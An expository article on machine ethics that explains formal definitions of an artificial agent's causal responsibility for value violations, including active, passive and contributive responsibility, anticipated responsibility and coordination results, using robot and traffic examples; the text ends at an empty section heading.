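# Responsibility and regret in machine ethics: judging an artificial agent by the values it is responsible for violating

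## Values, plans and the meanings of "responsible"

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and moral philosophy that studies how to build machines that act ethically without a human directing each step. It concerns how the machines themselves treat people and other machines, rather than how people use them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the field and found 49 papers that described 48 such machines in enough detail to classify. Researchers give two main reasons for the work: they fear the harm that autonomous systems could do, and they hope to understand ethical theories better by making them precise enough for a computer.

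An agent that pursues several values will sometimes violate one of them, and other agents will often have contributed to the violation. In a series of papers beginning in 2022, Umberto Grandi, Emiliano Lorini and Timothy Parker, computer scientists at the University of Toulouse, developed a way for a machine to choose what to do partly by working out which violations it would be responsible for. They also proved that minimising this responsibility amounts to minimising a form of regret that decision theorists have studied since the mid-twentieth century. Whether a machine can be responsible in the sense that makes it appropriate to blame a person is a separate and contested question.

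A robot that plans with values is an explicit ethical agent, the third of four steps on James Moor's often-cited scale, which Tolmeijer and colleagues set out. An ethical-impact agent merely has moral consequences, as an assembly robot does when it displaces a worker. An implicit ethical agent, such as an autopilot, has safety designed into it but no ethics spelled out in its software. An explicit ethical agent draws on ethical premises that an engineer could find in its program. A fully ethical agent makes moral judgments and can justify them, and so far only human beings qualify.

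The Toulouse robots have values only in the sense that their programs contain them, and some philosophers think that is too little to count as ethics. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in weak versions of machine ethics a machine counts as "having an ethics" even though it lacks things normally required for one, such as reflection, while strong versions may describe machines that do not exist. The first complaint applies to the Toulouse robots. It doesn't affect the formal results, but it is a reason to use words like "responsible" carefully.

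There is also no agreed moral theory to program in, as *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out. The Toulouse group responds by leaving the content of the values open and specifying only their form.

### Values as conditions on a history

In computer science, planning means finding a course of action that leads from a given starting point to a goal. Classical planning has one goal. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) instead gives the planner several values, some moral ("do not harm humans") and some practical ("do not leave doors open").

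In the model, a state is a list of the basic facts that hold at one moment, such as whether someone is blocking the corridor. Rules determine how each action changes those facts. A history is the complete sequence of states and actions when the agents start in some state and act for a set number of steps, up to a limit called the horizon. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions. In a strategy, each action depends on what has happened so far, so a strategy can include an instruction such as "go to the bins, but if somebody is standing in front of them, sweep the floor first".

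A value is then a condition that a history either satisfies or violates. The group writes these conditions in linear temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with extra operators for time. Two operators cover most cases, and a traffic example from Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, shows both. Two cars approach a junction, and at each step each car can move or wait. The first value is that no collision ever occurs:

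G ¬collision

The G means "always" and the ¬ means "not", so a history satisfies the formula if "collision" is false in every state from first to last. One collision violates it, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. The second value is that the first car gets across:

F crossed₁

The F means "eventually". A history satisfies this formula if "crossed₁" is true in at least one state, so a delay doesn't violate it as long as the car crosses before the horizon.

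If both cars move at once, they collide and neither can move again, which violates both values. If both wait until the horizon, the history satisfies the first value and violates the second. If one car waits a step and then follows the other across, the history satisfies both.

The notation can also express more complicated conditions, such as closing an outside door immediately after opening it whenever the weather is cold. Grandi and colleagues concede that it handles badly values that people satisfy by degrees. For example, a history with ten collisions violates "no collision ever occurs" as much as a history with one.

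### Ranking histories level by level

The agent's values do not all matter equally. A value base sorts them into levels of priority, Ω₁ for the most important, Ω₂ for the next, and so on. To compare two histories, count how many values each satisfies at the top level. If the counts differ, the history with the higher count is better and the comparison stops there. If they are equal, go down a level. In symbols, history H₂ is better than history H₁ if, at the first level k where the counts differ,

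|Sat(Ωₖ, H₁)| < |Sat(Ωₖ, H₂)|

where Sat(Ωₖ, H) is the set of level-k values that H satisfies and the bars stand for the number of things in a set. If the counts agree at every level, the two histories rank equally.

The 2022 paper illustrates the idea with a robot that is delivering blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air-horn, which annoys people. Its goals of arriving and of arriving without delay are at the third level.

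| Values satisfied | Ask, then move | Sound the horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: never do anything dangerous | 1 | 1 |
| Level 2: never annoy anyone | 1 | 0 |
| Level 3: arrive; arrive without delay | 1 | 2 |

The two plans would tie at three each in a plain total. The level-by-level count favours asking, because the plans first differ at level 2. If a delivery is urgent, the designers can rank the robot's goals above politeness, and then sounding the horn is the better plan. But near the operating theatre the horn is dangerous, so the top level favours asking no matter how urgent the delivery is.

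The obvious alternative to ranking values would be to give them numerical weights. Grandi, Lorini and Parker rejected weights in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, a 2023 conference paper, because they wanted to guarantee that no number of lesser values, such as politeness, could override safety. Their ranking is somewhat rigid as a result, since one top-level value outweighs any number of values below it and all values on the same level count equally.

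Sometimes no plan satisfies every value. The 2022 paper calls this a moral conflict, even when some of the values have little to do with morality. The 2023 conference paper gives an example with a childcare robot, Rob, and two children, Adam and Beth. Each child should end up with at least one toy, nobody should take a toy from anyone else, and the children should end up with equal numbers of toys. Rob can satisfy all three values with two toys, but not with one. If making sure each child has a toy ranks highest, his best plan is to give the one toy to either child and leave the other with nothing. If equality ranks highest, his best plan is to keep the toy, so that neither child has one.

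The example also shows how much depends on the ranking. The authors deliberately say very little about where it comes from. It is also hard for a machine to find out that it faces a conflict. Grandi and colleagues proved that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. Comparing two given plans by their values, however, is quick.

### Anna and Ben

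A further difficulty arises when there are several agents. A plan for all of them fixes a single history, which the value base can rank, but a plan for one agent fixes only that agent's actions, and the rest of the history depends on what the others do.

Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, study this with the example of Anna, a cleaning robot in a shopping centre. Anna's tasks are to water the plants, empty the bins, clean the windows, collect the litter and sweep the floor. All five are equally important, so Anna's value base has a single level, and the better of two histories is the one with more tasks done.

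Ben is a customer who can help or hinder Anna, for instance by standing in front of a bin she needs to empty. He need not mean any harm, and the paper describes its approach as most natural where agents have different goals but do not compete directly. Anna knows the layout of her world and what each action does in it. She does not know what Ben will do or which of his possible strategies is most likely, and she cannot talk to him. Her five tasks may be compatible with one another, so if one is left undone at the end of the day, the cause may be Ben's actions or her own rather than a moral conflict.

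### Four senses of "responsible"

"Anna is responsible for the unwatered plants" could mean several things. The weakest claim is that she is causally responsible, meaning that her actions, or her failure to act, contributed to the outcome. The Toulouse definitions are meant to capture this sense, which does not depend on Anna's mental state.

Moral responsibility is the kind that typically merits praise or blame. In the junction paper, Parker and colleagues decline to formalise it because philosophers disagree widely about its conditions. They give one necessary condition, that the agent knew its actions would, or in some cases could, lead to the outcome, but say it is not sufficient. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whom Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, had drawn a similar distinction. They call an agent morally *accountable* for something morally significant if it is the source of it,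 and morally *responsible* only if it also has the right intentional states, such as beliefs and aims.

"Responsible" can also refer to a duty in advance. At nine in the morning, before anything has gone wrong, watering the plants is Anna's responsibility, meaning that she is obliged to see it done. Philosophers call this forward-looking responsibility, and they call responsibility for what has already happened backward-looking. Someone can have the first without the second. If Ben made watering impossible, Anna may have had the duty to water the plants without being responsible for their being dry.

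Legal liability is different again, because it determines who must answer for harm in law, which may not be the agent that caused it. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that there is not yet a comprehensive liability framework for autonomous agents. It argues that manufacturers whose agents cause harm intentionally should meet a higher standard than those whose agents cause it negligently or by accident. Under this proposal, the agent's conduct would affect the case, but the manufacturer would be liable.

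The technical papers do not always keep these meanings separate. The 2024 paper defines "liable" in a sense unrelated to the law. More seriously, Grandi and colleagues' toy-sharing paper counts an agent as "blameworthy" for any value that it is causally responsible for violating. Under the condition they set out in the junction paper, causal responsibility is not enough for blame in the ordinary moral sense. It is safer to call the agent "causally responsible for a violation", which is what the toy-sharing paper defines.

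### What it means to judge an agent

"Judging" is also ambiguous. It can mean ranking Anna's strategies before she acts, as a designer would to decide which one she should follow given that Ben might do anything. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that choose randomly between actions, and studies agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they may incur.

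A supervisor who looks at the dry plants in the evening is instead assessing Anna's conduct in one history that has already happened. To say what would have happened had Anna acted otherwise, the supervisor has to know how Ben would have reacted, and may not be able to tell that from what Ben actually did. Parker and colleagues admit in the Anna paper that full knowledge of everyone's strategies is a very strong requirement, particularly when some of the agents are human.

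Blaming Anna would go further than either, because it would treat her as deserving a certain response for what she did. This assumes she is the kind of thing that can deserve one.

A scenario adapted from the 2024 paper shows these differences. Anna has two strategies, trying to water the plants and attempting nothing. Ben either blocks every task or leaves Anna free to water the plants.

| | Ben blocks every task | Ben leaves the plants clear |
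|---|---|---|
| Anna sets out to water the plants | nothing done | plants watered |
| Anna does not try | nothing done | nothing done |

In one case, Anna sets out to water the plants and Ben blocks her. No task gets done, and she could not have changed that. In another case, Ben leaves the plants clear and Anna does not try to water them. Again no task gets done, but she could have watered the plants. The two histories are equal under the value base, since each satisfies none of the five values. They differ at least in passive responsibility, which an agent bears for a violation that it could have prevented while everyone else acted as they did. Anna bears it for the dry plants only in the second case.

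In the bottom-left cell, Anna does not try, but Ben would have stopped her anyway, so in the evening the supervisor cannot hold her responsible for the plants. But her strategy was still the worse choice in the morning, because it could never do better than the other and might have done worse.

Whether an agent is responsible also depends on what "could have" means. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) takes it to require a strategy that prevents the outcome whatever the others do. If Anna and Ben choose at the same moment, Anna has no such strategy, so on this stricter reading she is not responsible even when she does not try to prevent the outcome.

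The central question is therefore whether to judge an artificial agent by every value that its history violates, or only by the violations for which it is responsible. Judging by responsibility raises a further question about blame, because Anna can be causally responsible for the dry plants without understanding anything about them. It is not obvious that this kind of responsibility is a reason to blame her.

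## Causing, allowing and contributing to a violation

To hold Anna responsible for the dry plants, a supervisor has to say how her conduct was connected to them. She may have made the outcome certain, let it happen, or brought it about together with other agents. In the junction paper, Parker and colleagues define a form of causal responsibility for each.

The definitions apply retrospectively to a single history, given full knowledge of what every agent did. A joint plan Π gives every agent a plan, and H(Π) is the history that results when the agents carry out Π from the actual starting state. The outcome ω is usually the violation of a value. For the value "no collision ever occurs", ω is the statement that a collision occurs at some point. H(Π) ⊨ ω means that ω is true of the history, and H(Π) ⊭ ω means that it is false.

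### Active and passive responsibility

An agent i is actively responsible for ω if its own plan guaranteed ω whatever the other agents did, and ω was not inevitable. In symbols, i is actively responsible for ω in Π if

- H(Π′) ⊨ ω for every joint plan Π′ that gives i the same plan as Π, and
- H(Π″) ⊭ ω for at least one joint plan Π″.

Without the condition on Π″, every agent would be actively responsible for the sunrise, which happens under every joint plan.

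Anna was passively responsible for the dry plants when Ben left them clear and she did not try, because trying would have changed the outcome. In symbols, an agent i is passively responsible for ω in Π if

- H(Π) ⊨ ω, and
- H(Π′) ⊭ ω for at least one joint plan Π′ that gives every agent except i the same plan as Π.

To test for active responsibility, we hold the agent's plan fixed and vary everyone else's, whereas to test for passive responsibility, we vary the agent's plan and hold everyone else's fixed. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the difference between making an outcome happen and merely letting it happen.

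Suppose both cars at the junction move at the first step and collide. The first car is passively responsible for the collision, because it could have waited one step and then followed the second car across. It is not actively responsible, because the second car could also have prevented the collision by waiting. The same is true of the second car.

Now suppose both cars wait until the horizon. A car that never moves will fail to cross whatever the other does, so each car is actively responsible for its own failure to cross. Each is also passively responsible for it, since the other car was standing still and the way was clear.

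The word "passive" can mislead, because active responsibility depends on whether an agent's plan was enough by itself to guarantee the outcome, not on whether the agent moved. The car that sat still is actively responsible for not crossing, since its plan to do nothing guaranteed that, whereas the car that drove into a collision is passively rather than actively responsible because its plan alone did not guarantee one.

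An agent can also be actively responsible without being passively responsible. Braham and van Hees's *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009 draft, published in *Mind* in 2012) describes two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment. If either shot is enough to kill, each sniper's plan guarantees the death, so each is actively responsible. But neither is passively responsible, because if one had held his fire, the other would still have killed the victim.

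### Three men and a car

Suppose three men push a car off a cliff, and the car is heavy enough to need two of them. No man's pushing guaranteed the fall, because the other two could have stopped, so nobody is actively responsible. Nobody is passively responsible either, because if any one man had stopped, the other two would still have pushed the car over. A supervisor with only these two definitions would have to hold none of the men responsible. Parker and colleagues find it intuitive that each man is at least somewhat responsible, so they add contributive responsibility to cover such cases.

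An agent i is contributively responsible for ω if it was a needed member of a group whose actions guaranteed ω. In symbols, H(Π) ⊨ ω, and there is a group J containing i such that

- H(Π′) ⊨ ω for every joint plan Π′ that gives all the members of J the same plans as Π, and
- H(Π″) ⊭ ω for at least one joint plan Π″ that gives all the members of J except i the same plans as Π.

The first and second men form a group whose pushing guarantees the fall, whatever the third man does. Without the first man, the second man's pushing does not guarantee it, so the first man is a contributor. The same reasoning applied to the other pairs shows that all three men are contributors. No man is needed in the group of all three, since any two are enough, but the definition requires only one group in which the man is needed. If the third man had stood and watched, there would be no such group for him, and the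 other two would be passively responsible as well as contributors.

| What happened | Actively responsible | Passively responsible | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars move and collide | neither car | both cars | both cars |
| Both cars wait, so the first never crosses | first car | first car | first car |
| Two snipers each fire a fatal shot | both snipers | neither sniper | both snipers |
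| Three men push a car that needs two | nobody | nobody | all three men |

Parker and colleagues adapted the idea from Braham and van Hees, who had taken it from legal theory, where it is called the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together suffice for the effect but would not suffice without it. Braham and van Hees (2009) explain in *Degrees of Causation* why simpler tests fail, using an example with the same structure as the car. Three walkers lift a tree trunk off a trapped jogger when two could have done it. No walker's lifting was sufficient or necessary for the rescue, and the jogger would still have been freed if any one walker had not helped. By the simpler tests, then, none of the walkers caused the rescue.

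Every agent who is actively or passively responsible for an outcome is also a contributor to it. Parker and colleagues prove the stronger result that any outcome that occurs and was not inevitable has at least one contributor. If we hold everyone's plan fixed, only one history is possible, so the whole group guarantees the outcome. The outcome is no longer guaranteed if we hold nobody's plan fixed, because some joint plan avoids it. So if we release the agents one at a time, at some step those whose plans are still fixed stop guaranteeing the outcome, and the agent just released is a contributor. In the car example, releasing one man leaves two who still guarantee the fall, but releasing another leaves one who does not, so whichever man is released second is a contributor.

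The theorem depends on a world without chance, in which the starting state and the agents' actions determine everything that happens. If a car's brakes can fail at random, fixing everyone's plan no longer determines the history, so the first step of the proof fails. One could count nature as an agent, but then nature might be the only contributor. Finding out whether an agent contributed can also take a lot of computation, since a program may have to check every group that contains the agent. With twenty agents, there are more than half a million such groups.

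Another difficulty arises if agents follow strategies instead of fixed plans. Braham and van Hees describe an assassin who resolves to shoot the victim in the afternoon only if a colleague has not poisoned him in the morning. The colleague uses the poison, and the assassin never fires. But his strategy guaranteed the death, so the NESS test counts him as a cause, which Braham and van Hees call "clearly counterintuitive". They think the test works only on the actions people actually performed. The junction paper avoids this problem because its agents have plans, and a plan not to shoot does not guarantee anyone's death. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) describes Braham and van Hees's account as the most influential formalisation to combine causation with what the agent knew, but objects more broadly to their use of game theory, rather than causal models, to define causation.

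### How much each man contributed

Contributive responsibility is all or nothing. Each of the three men is a contributor, and he would be no less of one if ten men had pushed. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), use causal models to give responsibility a degree. They count the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on this agent alone. If that number is k, the agent's degree of responsibility is

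1/(k + 1)

and an agent that is not a cause at all has degree 0. Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people have to change sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six is decisive already and has degree 1.

The fall would have depended on any one of the three men only if one of the others had stopped pushing, so k is 1 and each man's degree is 1/2. If only two had pushed, each would have degree 1, and if ten had pushed, 1/9. In these cases a degree of 1 coincides with passive responsibility, since k is 0 exactly when the agent could have prevented the outcome while everyone else acted as they did.

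The three men's degrees add up to one and a half and the six voters' to six, so the degrees are not shares of a fixed total. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and they mention cases the measure handles poorly. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each person on the winning side of a 100–99 election, though members of the larger group may feel that their responsibility is more diffuse. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999, the measure gives both people the same degree. Chockler and Halpern propose weights to correct this. They also note that American tort law often rejects reduced degrees of responsibility, on the principle that a wrongdoer is no less responsible because someone else also caused the injury.

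Braham and van Hees regard Chockler and Halpern's number as a measure of causal contribution, despite its name. They propose a different measure, a version of the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which political scientists use to measure voting power. It is based on how often an agent's action is a necessary part of a set of actions sufficient for the outcome. Each man who pushed the car is needed in two of the three possible pairs. There are six such instances in all, so an index of this kind gives each man 2/6, or 1/3.

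The half measures how far a man was from being able to stop the fall by himself, while the third is his share of what the men did together. The third would be more useful for dividing the bill for the car. Neither number depends on what the men knew.

### What the agent knew

Parker and colleagues call causal responsibility "agentive" if the agent also meets their knowledge condition for moral responsibility. They consider what the agent knows after it has chosen its own plan but before it learns what the others will do. In their model, an agent always knows the effects of every action but may be unsure of the starting state. The first car, for instance, does not know whether the second car has already crossed.

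The knowledge condition makes a difference for active responsibility. It requires the agent's plan to guarantee the outcome in every starting state the agent considers possible. The car that waits until the horizon meets this condition, because it fails to cross no matter where the other car started. But suppose Anna empties a can over the plants without knowing whether it holds water or weedkiller. It holds weedkiller, and the plants die whatever anyone else does. Anna is actively responsible for their death, but not in the agentive sense, because she considered it possible that the can held water and the plants would live.

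The condition for passive responsibility is weaker, because the agent only allowed the outcome. The agent need only have considered the outcome possible. In this model it always did, because the actual starting state is always among those it considers possible, it knows what every action does, and it rules out no behaviour by the other agents. So every agent that is passively responsible is also agentively passively responsible, and the same holds for contributive responsibility. Anna could have left the can alone and knew it might hold weedkiller, so she is agentively passively responsible for the dead plants.

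The result depends more on the model's assumptions than on any fact about knowledge and responsibility. Agents in the junction model know the effects of all their actions, which rules out a case that Chockler and Halpern discuss. A doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, not knowing that it is dangerous for people with that condition, and the patient dies. Chockler and Halpern handle this case with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which depends on the agent's beliefs before it acted. Given what the doctor believed, his degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might reply that he should have known about a well-documented side effect and checked the patient's blood pressure, and that his degree of blame is high given what he would then have known.

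### Whether passive responsibility is too broad

An agent can be passively responsible for an outcome that it had every reason to think would not occur, because mere possibility is enough. Suppose that the second car looks parked, the first car moves, and the second car pulls out at the same instant. The first car is passively responsible for the collision, just as it would be if the second car had plainly been about to move. Parker and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more intuitive to require that the outcome was "reasonably likely" from the agent's perspective. Their model cannot express this requirement, because it contains no probabilities or information about what the other agents will probably do, and they leave this to future work.

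Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame takes into account what the agent believed. It is the average of the agent's degrees of responsibility in the situations it considered possible, weighted by how probable the agent thought each situation was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one of them has live bullets, though none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have them, each has degree of blame 1/10. At the junction, if the first car's program gives a probability of 1 in 100 that the second car will pull out, the degree of blame for moving is 1/100, and if the probability is 1 in 2, it is 1/2. This method needs the agent's probabilities, and Anna has none for Ben.

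Probabilities would not answer every objection. Suppose someone promises to water a neighbour's plant and forgets, and the plant dies. It would have lived if the Queen of England had watered it, so by the same reasoning her failure to water it was also a cause of its death. Braham and van Hees take this problem from the philosopher Helen Beebee, and it affects passive responsibility just as much. They answer that whoever makes the judgment must first decide which agents to include in the model, and they admit that this decision already draws on moral expectations. In the shopping centre, Ben is as passively responsible as Anna for the dry plants if he could have watered them himself. Anyone who thinks watering was Anna's job and not Ben's is relying on forward-looking responsibility, which the definition leaves out. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined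 definition of causality that accounts for what is normal or typical. Such a definition might distinguish a broken promise from the Queen's ordinary failure to water other people's plants.

It can also be unreasonable to expect the agent to have acted otherwise. Braham and van Hees imagine a driver who gives up his car to an armed man. The man then uses it in a bank robbery, and innocent people are injured. If refusing would have prevented the robbery, the driver is passively responsible for the injuries, even though he might have been killed for refusing. Braham and van Hees therefore hold an agent morally responsible only if it had an acceptable alternative that would have made it less likely to be a cause of the outcome.

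Braham and van Hees apply this requirement to a case from Philip Pettit, in which three workers vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety device. The rules require a majority on each of three questions: whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker answers no to a different question and so opposes the pay cut, but every question gets two yes votes and the cut goes through. Pettit concludes that only the group can be blamed. Yet each yes vote was decisive, so each worker is passively responsible for the cut. For Braham and van Hees, whether the workers are morally responsible depends on whether it would have been acceptable for them to vote against their honest opinions, which Pettit leaves open.

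Parker and colleagues also compare passive responsibility with a stricter notion, used by Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao, which requires that the agent could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Both cars in the collision are still to blame under this notion, since either could have ruled out a collision by never moving. But when both cars wait at the empty junction until time runs out, neither is to blame for failing to cross. Neither could have guaranteed a crossing, because the other might have moved at the same moment and hit it.

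De Giacomo and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the junction paper, accept that passive responsibility is responsibility only "in a weak sense". They say a robot that, like Anna, leaves a plant dry when it could have watered it is responsible "at least in a minimal sense". They keep the definition and add a narrower one for agents that also lack an excuse.

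## Foreseeing responsibility before acting

The definitions so far assign responsibility for a history that has already happened. They cannot tell Anna in the morning whether to set out for the plants, because she does not yet know what Ben will do. But she can run through everything Ben might do and ask, for each case, whether she would be responsible if the day went that way. In the junction paper, Parker and colleagues call this anticipating responsibility. An agent i anticipates responsibility of some type for an outcome ω under its plan π if there is

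- a starting state s that i considers possible, and
- a joint plan Π that gives i the plan π,

such that i bears that type of responsibility for ω when the agents carry out Π from s.

A single such result is enough, however unlikely. Parker and colleagues also considered requiring responsibility in every possible result, but found that condition too strong to be of much use.

Anna needs less information for this than the supervisor does in the evening. She only has to know what Ben could do, because she simulates each of his possible behaviours.

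In the Anna paper, Parker and colleagues explain why this helps with values that no agent can guarantee. If Anna could do more for the plants than she intends to, there is some way Ben could act that would let her extra effort save them. In that case she would be responsible for the dry plants, so she anticipates responsibility now. If she anticipates none, she is already doing all she can.

### Why the best and worst cases are not enough

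In the toy-sharing paper, Grandi and colleagues examine two simpler ways to compare plans when nobody knows what the other agents will do. An optimistic agent ranks its plans by the best history that could result from each, and a pessimistic agent ranks them by the worst.

Suppose several robots share the goal of emptying a bin, and any of them can do it. If one robot does nothing, another may empty the bin, so the best result is the same as if the first robot had emptied it. An optimistic robot therefore has no reason to prefer either plan, and if all the robots are optimistic, the bin may stay full. Grandi and colleagues call a situation resilient if, whatever plan an agent picks, the others could still bring about one of the best possible histories. They prove that optimistic comparison ranks all plans equally in resilient situations.

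Pessimistic comparison would favour emptying the bin, since the worst result of doing nothing is a full bin. But it fails for Rob, the childcare robot, when he starts with all the toys. Adam can make each of Rob's gifts fail by reaching for the same toy at the same moment, and if Rob does nothing, the two children can block each other by reaching for the same toy. Either way, neither child ends up with a toy, and somebody has broken the rule against taking. The worst case is therefore equally bad whatever Rob does, even if he plans to take toys himself. Grandi and colleagues call such situations fragile and prove that pessimistic comparison ranks all plans equally in them.

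Optimistic comparison does work for Rob, because taking a toy breaks the rule even in the best case. But using the two methods together would not always be enough, for example if Anna's situation were changed slightly so that Ben might also water the plants himself.

| | Ben waters the plants | Ben leaves them clear | Ben blocks Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna sets out to water them | watered | watered | dry |
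| Anna does not try | watered | dry | dry |

Both rows have the same best and worst cases. Trying is better only in the middle column, which neither method uses. Anticipated passive responsibility distinguishes the two rows. If Anna does not try and Ben leaves the plants clear, she will be responsible for their being dry. If she tries, the plants will be dry only if Ben blocks her, and then she could not have prevented it.

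Grandi and colleagues show that the same test settles the two original examples. A robot that leaves the bin alone would be passively responsible if no other robot emptied it, whereas a robot that empties the bin would not be responsible. Rob anticipates both active and passive responsibility for breaking the rule if he plans to take a toy from a child, but neither if he plans not to, even though Adam may break the rule.

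### What an agent can always avoid

Parker and colleagues prove that for any outcome, an agent has at least one plan under which it does not anticipate active responsibility in the agentive sense, so it never has to knowingly guarantee the outcome. If some joint plan avoids the outcome from a starting state the agent considers possible, the agent can adopt its part of that plan, and as far as it knows the outcome might not occur. If there is no such joint plan, the outcome is inevitable, and nobody is responsible for it.

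Parker and colleagues suggest that engineers could use this result to verify that a robot will never be actively responsible for violating a given value. But the guarantee would be weak. Even a car that drives into the junction without looking avoids active responsibility for a collision, because the other car might wait.

The result also depends on the responsibility being agentive. Suppose Anna has two unmarked cans, one of water and one of weedkiller, and the plants will die unless she waters them today. Either can she chooses may be the weedkiller, and if it is, her choice guarantees the plants' death. She therefore anticipates plain active responsibility under every plan. But she avoids the agentive kind by using either can, because she does not know that the one she picks will kill the plants. She does know that they will die if she does nothing.

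The theorem also covers only one outcome at a time. If a robot alone controls a door and has the values "the door ends open" and "the door ends shut", it will be actively responsible for violating one of them whatever it does.

Avoiding passive responsibility is more demanding. Suppose an agent has a plan that guarantees a goal that could otherwise fail. Parker and colleagues prove that a plan then avoids anticipated passive responsibility for failure if and only if it guarantees the goal. If the agent followed any other plan and the goal failed, it could have prevented the failure by following one that guaranteed success. In the bin example, every robot sets off to empty the bin, though one would be enough, because each has to allow for the possibility that none of the others will.

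### Two robots and two tables

Parker and colleagues prove a coordination theorem for goals that no agent can guarantee alone. If such a goal is achievable, and every agent follows a plan under which it does not anticipate passive responsibility for failure, then the agents achieve the goal, even if they cannot communicate.

One of the paper's examples has two robots, each next to its own table. Each robot can lift its table or do nothing, and the goal is for both tables to be up at the end. In a simplified version, each robot acts once.

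| | Second robot lifts | Second robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| First robot lifts | goal achieved | goal fails |
| First robot does nothing | goal fails | goal fails |

If the first robot does nothing, the second may lift. The goal then fails, and the first robot could have prevented this by lifting, so it anticipates passive responsibility. If the first robot lifts, the goal fails only if the second does nothing, and then the first could not have prevented the failure. Lifting is therefore its only plan without anticipated passive responsibility. The same reasoning applies to the second robot, so both lift and the goal is achieved. Neither robot has to predict that the other will lift, or even assume that the other cares about the goal.

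Lifting remains the right choice if the first robot does not know which table the second is next to. If both are next to the same table, nobody can lift the other table, so failure is inevitable and neither robot is responsible for it.

The general proof uses the theorem that any outcome that occurs and was not inevitable has at least one contributor. Suppose that an achievable goal fails. Then some agent i contributed to the failure as a needed member of a group whose plans guaranteed it. Because i was needed, the other agents could act in some way, with the rest of the group still following its plans, that would let a different plan for i succeed. If the others act that way but i keeps to its original plan, the whole group is following its plans, so the goal fails, though i could have prevented this. Agent i is passively responsible in that possible history, so it anticipated passive responsibility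 when it chose its plan. So if no agent anticipates passive responsibility, the goal cannot fail.

The middle of this proof shows that any agent that might contribute to an outcome also anticipates passive responsibility for it. For example, before the three men push the car off the cliff, each has to consider that one of the others may hold back, and his own push would then decide the outcome. Each man therefore anticipates passive responsibility, although none of them is passively responsible if all three push.

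The theorem also implies that if only some agents in a group are careful and an achievable goal fails, the contributors must be among the agents that did anticipate passive responsibility. When the first robot lifts its table and the second does nothing, only the second is a contributor.

### When every plan carries responsibility

The coordination theorem does not apply if some agent has no plan free of anticipated passive responsibility, and such cases are common. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each must step to its own left or right. They pass if both step left or both step right, and collide otherwise. If the first robot chooses left, the second may choose right, and then the first could have prevented the collision by choosing right. The same problem arises if the first robot chooses right. Every plan carries anticipated passive responsibility, so the test does not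 help the robots choose.

The two cars at the junction face a similar problem, except that they must choose different moments to move rather than the same side. Suppose the first car's goal is to cross. If it moves at once, the second may do the same, and the first will fail to cross when it would have succeeded by waiting. If it waits a step and then moves, the second may do that too, and the first would have crossed by moving at once. If it never moves, the road may turn out to be clear, and it would have crossed by moving. Whatever it plans to do, the car therefore anticipates passive responsibility for failing to cross.

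A rule of the road would solve both problems, but only if the agents could assume that others would follow it. They cannot assume this in the junction model, because every behaviour of the other agents counts as possible. The framework of De Giacomo and colleagues lets a designer specify conditions that the agent's environment always obeys, so that the agent considers only the behaviours that meet them.

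A conflict between values can also leave an agent with no plan that avoids responsibility for violating one of them, even when no other agents are acting. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel formalise what they call the Asimovian principle, after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. It forbids any plan that ends in harm another plan would have avoided, which amounts to forbidding passive responsibility for harm. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Either choice leads to deaths that the other would have avoided, so the principle permits neither.

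De Giacomo and colleagues study the problem for strategies, which can respond to events. In their example, a robot must ensure that a plant gets watered exactly once in a day, but it may rain. No strategy guarantees this whether or not it rains. If the robot waters the plant in the morning and it rains in the evening, the plant gets watered twice, and the robot should have left it alone. If the robot never waters the plant and no rain falls, it should have watered the plant once.

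De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent avoids anticipated passive responsibility exactly when its strategy is dominant, meaning it succeeds against every behaviour of the environment against which any other strategy would succeed. As the plant shows, there may be no dominant strategy. But there is always a best-effort strategy, for which no alternative does at least as well against every behaviour and better against some. They prove that an agent with a best-effort strategy avoids a narrower form of responsibility, inexcusable passive responsibility, which requires that the alternative that would have prevented the outcome was at least as good against every behaviour.

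They argue that this makes inexcusable responsibility the most useful kind for choosing a strategy. The agent can always avoid it by choosing a best-effort strategy, and it gives up nothing by doing so. If some strategy guarantees the goal, every best-effort strategy guarantees it too, and if some strategy is dominant, every best-effort strategy is dominant. But coordination is no longer assured. In the corridor, left and right are both best-effort choices, so the two robots can bump into each other without either being inexcusably responsible.

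### How hard it is to compute

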